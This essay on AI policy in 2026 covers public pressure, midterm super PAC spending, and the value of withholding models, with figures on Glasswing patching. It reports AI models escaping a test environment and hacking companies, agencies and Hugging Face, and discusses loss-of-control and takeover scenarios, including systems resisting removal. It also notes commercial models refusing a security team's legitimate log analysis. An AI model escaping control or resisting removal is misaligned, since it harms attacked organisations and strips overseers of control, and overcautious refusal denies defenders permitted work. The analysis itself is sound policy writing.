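Public concern usually affects policy in stages. A visible event draws attention to a problem, organised groups turn that attention into demands, and officials then decide whether to act. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a workable proposal has to be ready when attention peaks, because the opportunity may not last.

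Events often happen in this order without one causing the next. Better evidence would be a politician who changed position and credibly explained why, or a difference in policy between places that were alike except in how worried their voters were.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Employees of the leading companies published their open letter a week later, and in September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Axios traces the pressure to April, when Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden software flaws. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, and said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code. The July disclosure probably strengthened a campaign that was already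 under way.

The strongest American action of the year, the June order that forced Anthropic to switch off Fable, did not follow this sequence. The government was responding to findings by Amazon's researchers, and it gave the order in an unpublished letter. Officials can act quickly on a technical warning without public pressure.

### President Trump's change of tone

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump described fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

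Voters may have influenced him. In the September AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and an election was approaching. But the heads of the leading companies were also asking for a slowdown, AI agents had broken into several government agencies, and he was preparing to meet Xi Jinping. All this happened within a few weeks, and little public evidence shows which mattered most to him.

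The election results can't explain the task force, because he announced it a month before the vote. His party's losses don't seem to have persuaded him to go further in regulating AI either. On 19 November, after the vote, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He now speaks of risks he had dismissed, but nothing suggests that he would sign a strict law.

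### The midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and has support from Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

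Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. These figures don't show which cause was more popular, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost. In response to the campaign against him, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

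By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes their change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. This is some of the better evidence that public opinion mattered, since people paid to win elections seem to have decided that visible help from the AI industry could hurt a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he still endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

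Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several who had campaigned against data centres won in places where the industry is building heavily, including Texas and Ohio. But voters were angry above all about prices, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. According to CBS News, most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. So it is hard to say how many seats AI changed, if any.

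Public opinion had its clearest effect locally, where it led directly to votes in forty-three cities to restrict data centres. Many residents may have been thinking about electricity bills or land rather than dangerous AI, and a company that one city turns away can build in another. But if enough places refused, companies would struggle to add the computing power they need for larger training runs.

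Passing AI regulation is much harder in Congress, where a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. The new Democratic majority can hold hearings and demand documents without his consent, so exposing what companies are doing may be easier than restricting it.

### A warning in a Chinese party journal

In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about such a risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

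China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so public concern influences policy differently there. An essay in *Qiushi* shows party officials which ideas are acceptable and may prepare them for a new policy. The essay appeared in the same month as Trump's meeting with Xi and after months of warnings from American companies, but there is no public evidence that either prompted it.

The essay may matter more for what Americans can learn from it. In an assurance game, each side will hold back only if it thinks the other accepts the danger, and American opponents of a slowdown often say that China would never stop. An official warning makes that claim harder to defend. But China gives up little by publishing one, and a country that is behind has other reasons to want the country ahead to slow down. A decision to delay a Chinese model for safety reasons would be much stronger evidence that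 China accepts the danger.

### What works against public pressure

Companies that oppose a law have an advantage, because they need to win at only one stage of the process, while its supporters have to win at every stage. Companies may also be able to shape opinion. Barnett expects them to use their own AI systems for persuasion, and cites an AI-generated news site that attacked critics and was apparently funded by an AI company. The money is often hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. The industry is divided, however. Public First also relies on AI money, so some of what looks like public pressure is a dispute between rival companies and their founders.

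A second obstacle is dependence on AI. As people and businesses rely on it more, they have more to lose from restraint, and Barnett worries that the public may come to support continued development. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four adults now use chatbots every day. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' views of AI were getting worse even as they used it more.

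People can still oppose a slowdown in a technology they dislike if it would cost them money. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a law that sharply slowed development could reduce many people's retirement savings. Barnett would limit the harm by letting everyone keep using existing models. That would protect people who depend on today's AI, but not investors who bought shares expecting much better AI.

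Fear of a rival country seems to influence leaders more than voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 75% of voters in each party chose a careful approach over racing to be first.

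These answers might change in a crisis, such as China releasing a clearly stronger model, because the polls asked people about a race in which the United States was ahead. Warnings about AI can also encourage racing, as the Einstein–Szilard letter did with the atomic bomb. Campaigners can reduce this risk by stressing dangers that would harm whichever country built the system, such as losing control of it.

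### Does alarm produce bad rules?

Some people think public alarm is a poor basis for law. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that frightened people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. They may then demand rules that cost more than they are worth, and these rules can outlast the fear. American nuclear safety rules, which raised the cost of building power plants, may be an example. People also tend to direct their alarm at things they can see, such as data centres, but a city that bans data centres obstructs a hospital's software as much as a frontier training run.

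The June order against Fable supports this view, if Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same exploit.

But that order was crude partly because Congress had not passed a law on when and how officials could stop a model. Officials will act in an emergency with or without a good procedure, and legislators are more likely to write a good one beforehand. They can also limit the damage from a mistake by giving the law an expiry date and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against the most catastrophic risks.

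After months of warnings, break-ins and polls, the US Congress had still passed no law to slow frontier AI development by the end of November. The bad rules that critics of alarm predict have therefore not yet appeared at the national level. The risk of such rules justifies careful drafting, but it is a weak reason to wait until people stop worrying, because legislators may then lose interest too.

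## What is delay worth if dangerous capabilities spread anyway?

Even if a law kept every dangerous American model private, developers elsewhere could still build and publish their own. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months, so withholding a model usually only delays the spread of its capabilities. The value of that delay depends on who has to wait and what everyone else does in the meantime.

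### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the period when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI but the criminals can't do it yet. She thinks governments should use that time to prepare and give up trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading.

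Her argument is that a government can limit who builds the most advanced model by watching a few very large clusters, but matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, so it will become cheap even if it is very expensive at first.

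Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold new abilities back for a while, as they already do by keeping their best models closed. Researchers can also spot dangers earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with a harmful task, so that preparation starts sooner. Governments could use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, add new AI abilities to defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. Against disease, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of outbreaks. Toner is not an expert in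 either field and offers these only as examples.

She makes a strong case that restricting access to a fixed ability will eventually fail. But it doesn't follow that preparation will be finished in time, and she acknowledges that the buffer may be too short.

### How adaptation works against one threat

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the harm from an AI capability as a chain of five steps. Someone develops the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the last three.

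One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies their measures to a power grid.

| Type of measure | Purpose | Against an attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make the attack harder or riskier to attempt | Detect intruders early; cooperate with other countries to find and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Stop the attempt from succeeding | Use AI to find and repair flaws; share warnings between operators |
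| Remedy | Limit the damage if it succeeds | Give hospitals backup power; practise restarting the grid; compensate victims |

These measures work whichever model the attackers used and however they got it. Some are useful even if no attack comes. For example, a hospital also needs its generator when a storm cuts the power.

To adapt, a society has to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. Carrying out the response is often the hard part. People took decades to act against smoking after they understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues think success requires capable institutions, international coordination and a shared understanding among governments, companies and the public of what to do.

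Shared awareness is useful even if it never persuades a rival to slow down. Awareness of the danger helps two developers in a race only if each trusts the other to act on it, but a water company that learns what attackers will soon be able to do can protect itself whatever anyone else does.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to supplement restrictions on models, much as climate policy includes both cutting emissions and building flood defences. They cite an estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance.

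### Resilience or extraordinary powers?

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more political case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They prefer resilience (the capacity to withstand and recover from harm) to what they call extraordinary government action. An action is more extraordinary if it responds to harm not yet demonstrated, restricts people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Fable arguably met all three criteria.

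They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a society that relied on restricting them will have few other defences. Governments would also have to keep extending the restrictions to smaller developers, more kinds of access and perhaps the movement of researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found certain flaws far faster than unaided people. Defenders used the tools heavily because they knew their own systems best, and software became safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

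The precedent may apply less well to today's models. Older tools mostly found flaws, which a skilled person then had to exploit, but the strongest models can both find and exploit them.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments neglect resilience because a president can restrict a company with one order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government does badly. If they are right, the defences may not arrive in time, which counts against relying on resilience. They answer that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because AI won't be the last dangerous technology. That is a good reason to begin now, but it doesn't protect a hospital next year. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so in practice their position is close to Toner's.

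### Who has to wait?

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around this point, with three groups:

- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distill a closed model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
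- *Defenders* are spread across many organisations, and often have less money and fewer alternatives.
- *Casual misusers* put in little effort and mostly use whatever is easy to get.

Suppose a group finds a good enough substitute at a constant random rate of *λ* a year. The probability that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publishing the model gives everyone the capability at once, so this probability is also the share of the capability's value that publication adds for the group at that date.

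In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The benefit publication adds after one year depends on the chance that a group still lacks a substitute, which is e^(−0.95), or 39%, for the adversaries and e^(−0.70), or 50%, for the defenders. Casual misusers have almost no substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of publication.

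| Time after the developer withholds the model | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for casual misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

With these rates, withholding a model delays defenders longer than the serious attackers it is aimed at. It works best against casual misusers.

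The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hold defenders back. The company's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This was one incident, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Closed providers could solve the problem by giving verified security teams emergency access, as Commey suggests, without publishing their models.

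### Why the percentages don't settle the question

The 39% and 50% measure how much capability each group gains, not how much harm it causes or prevents. Suppose that full access would let defenders prevent 10 units of harm and let sophisticated adversaries cause 10. After a year, publication would prevent about 5 units and cause about 3.9, so it looks worthwhile. If casual misusers added 1 unit, the harm caused would almost equal the harm prevented, and if they added 2, publication would do more harm than good.

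Publication also has a lasting drawback, because nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The benefits of publication depend on defensive reach, meaning how many organisations get the model and turn it into working protection. A small hospital, for example, may be free to download a model but lack the hardware and staff to use it.

The rates could be wrong. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, publication would add 82% for the adversaries after a year and 22% for the defenders. The model might also be more useful for attack than for defence, and Commey's baseline assumes that it is, slightly. Defenders then still gain more from publication after a year than sophisticated adversaries do, but the gap is less than half what it would be if the model were equally useful for both.

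He then compares four policies, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions about these and other quantities.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give the model to selected defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights now, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these shares aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed is best in 32.3% of combinations. The share also rises with the severity of casual misuse, from 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Safeguards that experts can remove are still useful in Commey's analysis because they deter some casual misusers.

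Commey's model assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, a simplification that matters a lot for AI. When a developer publishes a comparable AI model, everyone can download it on the same day, including casual misusers, and withholding the original then does little to stop any of them. One company's restraint therefore protects the public from casual misuse only as long as every other developer of comparable models also withholds theirs.

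### Learning by waiting

Delay can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. A company learns by doing when it builds or deploys a larger system and sees what happens, but it may not be able to undo the result. Waiting lets evidence about existing systems accumulate, but people go without the benefits of the next system in the meantime.

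Suppose a new system would bring benefits of 10 a year over the next ten years if it is safe, but would do harm of 400 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or 50. If the developer could find out whether it was dangerous by waiting a year, and then release it only if it was safe, the expected value would be 0.9 × 90, or 81. If the developer learned nothing in that year and released it anyway, the expected value would be 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 400, or 41. A pause in which nobody studies the danger or prepares for it therefore only loses a year of benefits.

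Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control a company that gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than the rest of society. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company can scale up its technology in each period and changes the cap as it learns more. The company may know things the regulator doesn't, but if it chooses to go slower than the cap, that caution also benefits society.

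They prove that, in their model, no policy has a better worst-case result than the speed limit across the different things the company might know or want. Of the policies that do equally well, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They also show that the result holds if society can use the extra time to make the technology safer.

This is a good argument for pacing one company, or several that answer to the same regulator. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, and one could release the dangerous system during the example's one-year wait, causing the harm anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 pause letter was premature, because people learned a great deal from the larger models built after it and those models didn't cause significant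 harm.

### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and exploit them without human help. In April 2026, to give defenders a head start, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

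The head start lasted about five months. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong cyber abilities. The researchers thought the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that a head start works, meaning that a defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance is

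*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

His baseline for *μ* is 2.5, so a defender takes about five months on average. With *λ* at 0.95, a five-month head start works 55% of the time. If defenders took two years on average, it would work only 16% of the time. The most important factor is how quickly defenders can turn access to the model into repaired software.

Large companies seem to have moved fast. Within weeks, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

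Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been slower. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published its progress. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic's latest figures (2026) are for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
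| Of these, fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a bleaker count, taken from a review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's own account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September.

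KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of Anthropic's and VulnCheck's figures, explains that Anthropic's higher total of 629 includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Both counts understate what Glasswing achieved because they omit repairs that companies such as Microsoft made to their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its programme worked. Even by Anthropic's count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no fix after seven months.

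Some of the reports may not need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports to maintainers directly and warned that these could include false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and the other six described minor ones. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

VulnCheck argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers had exploited only two of the 442 public flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders dealt with the important ones first.

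AI has made it much faster to find software flaws than to deal with them. Aspen Digital concludes that repairs are now limited by how quickly reports can be checked, how much work maintainers can take on and how quickly organisations can install fixes. Anthropic says its own human reviewers are a bottleneck. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted findings and passes them to the people who need them, but it has not yet published results on repairs. More money for maintainers and reviewers would probably do more to make the next head start useful than extending it somewhat would.

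### When fixes come too late

A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and 107 days to fix others. If they kept fixing the known exploited flaws at the same rate, about 30% would still be unfixed after five months. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that organisations have reasons to be slow, since installing a fix can crash other software or may require shutting a system down.

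Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers the "patch gap". GLM-5.3's exploits for Firefox relied on this gap. Until the fix arrives, even users who install every update immediately are exposed. Software developers can reduce this risk by shipping fixes sooner after they publish the code.

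Attackers already exploit the time that organisations take to install fixes. In August 2026 an attacker began preparing to exploit a flaw in PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after a public warning about it. The attacker broke into the first real target less than four hours after starting to prepare, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*. Investigators eventually found at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries. But other defences limited the damage even where the fix came too late. The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, and a firewall stopped at least one attempt.

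Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports that India's cybersecurity agency expects organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours if attackers are already exploiting them. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners warned that such a deadline could encourage rushed fixes and disrupt large organisations' procedures for approving system changes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead makes software producers responsible for designing secure products and telling users about flaws. This puts the duty on those best able to prevent flaws, but it does little to get fixes installed faster.

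If attackers can act within hours, no realistic deadline will protect everyone. Organisations also need to limit remote access, separate their most important systems from the rest and practise recovery. These measures don't depend on knowing which flaw an attacker will use, so organisations can start them before a dangerous model exists.

### Where adaptation fails

Adaptation is least reliable where attack is much easier than defence, which may be the case for some biological threats. A software developer can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a new vaccine needs laboratory work, trials and factories, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. An attacker needs to succeed only once, and an infectious disease can keep spreading without further help.

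Kapoor and Narayanan reply that knowledge is only part of what a biological attack requires. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen DNA orders, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures are worthwhile even if AI adds little to the danger. But they work only if suppliers everywhere take part and the practical steps stay difficult.

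If these barriers fail, the remaining defenses take a long time to build. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly scale up production of treatments, but neither could be finished in a buffer of a few months. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote. There is therefore a stronger case for withholding a model with dangerous biological abilities for years, or for keeping the relevant knowledge out of its training data, even though this also holds back some useful research.

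Fast progress could also overwhelm people with threats they could have handled one at a time. A government might have to deal with new cyberattacks, biological risks and economic disruption within the same few years, with the same officials and budget. Toner says she doesn't like our chances in such a world.

Adaptation offers the least protection against AI systems that escape human control. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI until people can no longer supervise them. Society could limit automation in important roles until systems prove trustworthy, audit their decisions, and remove those that do harm. These measures could work while people can still remove a system, but not once it can resist removal. Toner explicitly leaves AI takeover out of her argument.

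There may also be no adaptation buffer for this danger. With misuse, the buffer exists because the first developer has a capability before criminals do. But a system that escapes control is dangerous as soon as its developer runs it, even if nobody else has a copy. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so keeping its weights private did not prevent the attack. People would have to prepare for an uncontrollable model before anyone trains it, and only slower development at the frontier can give them more time to do so.
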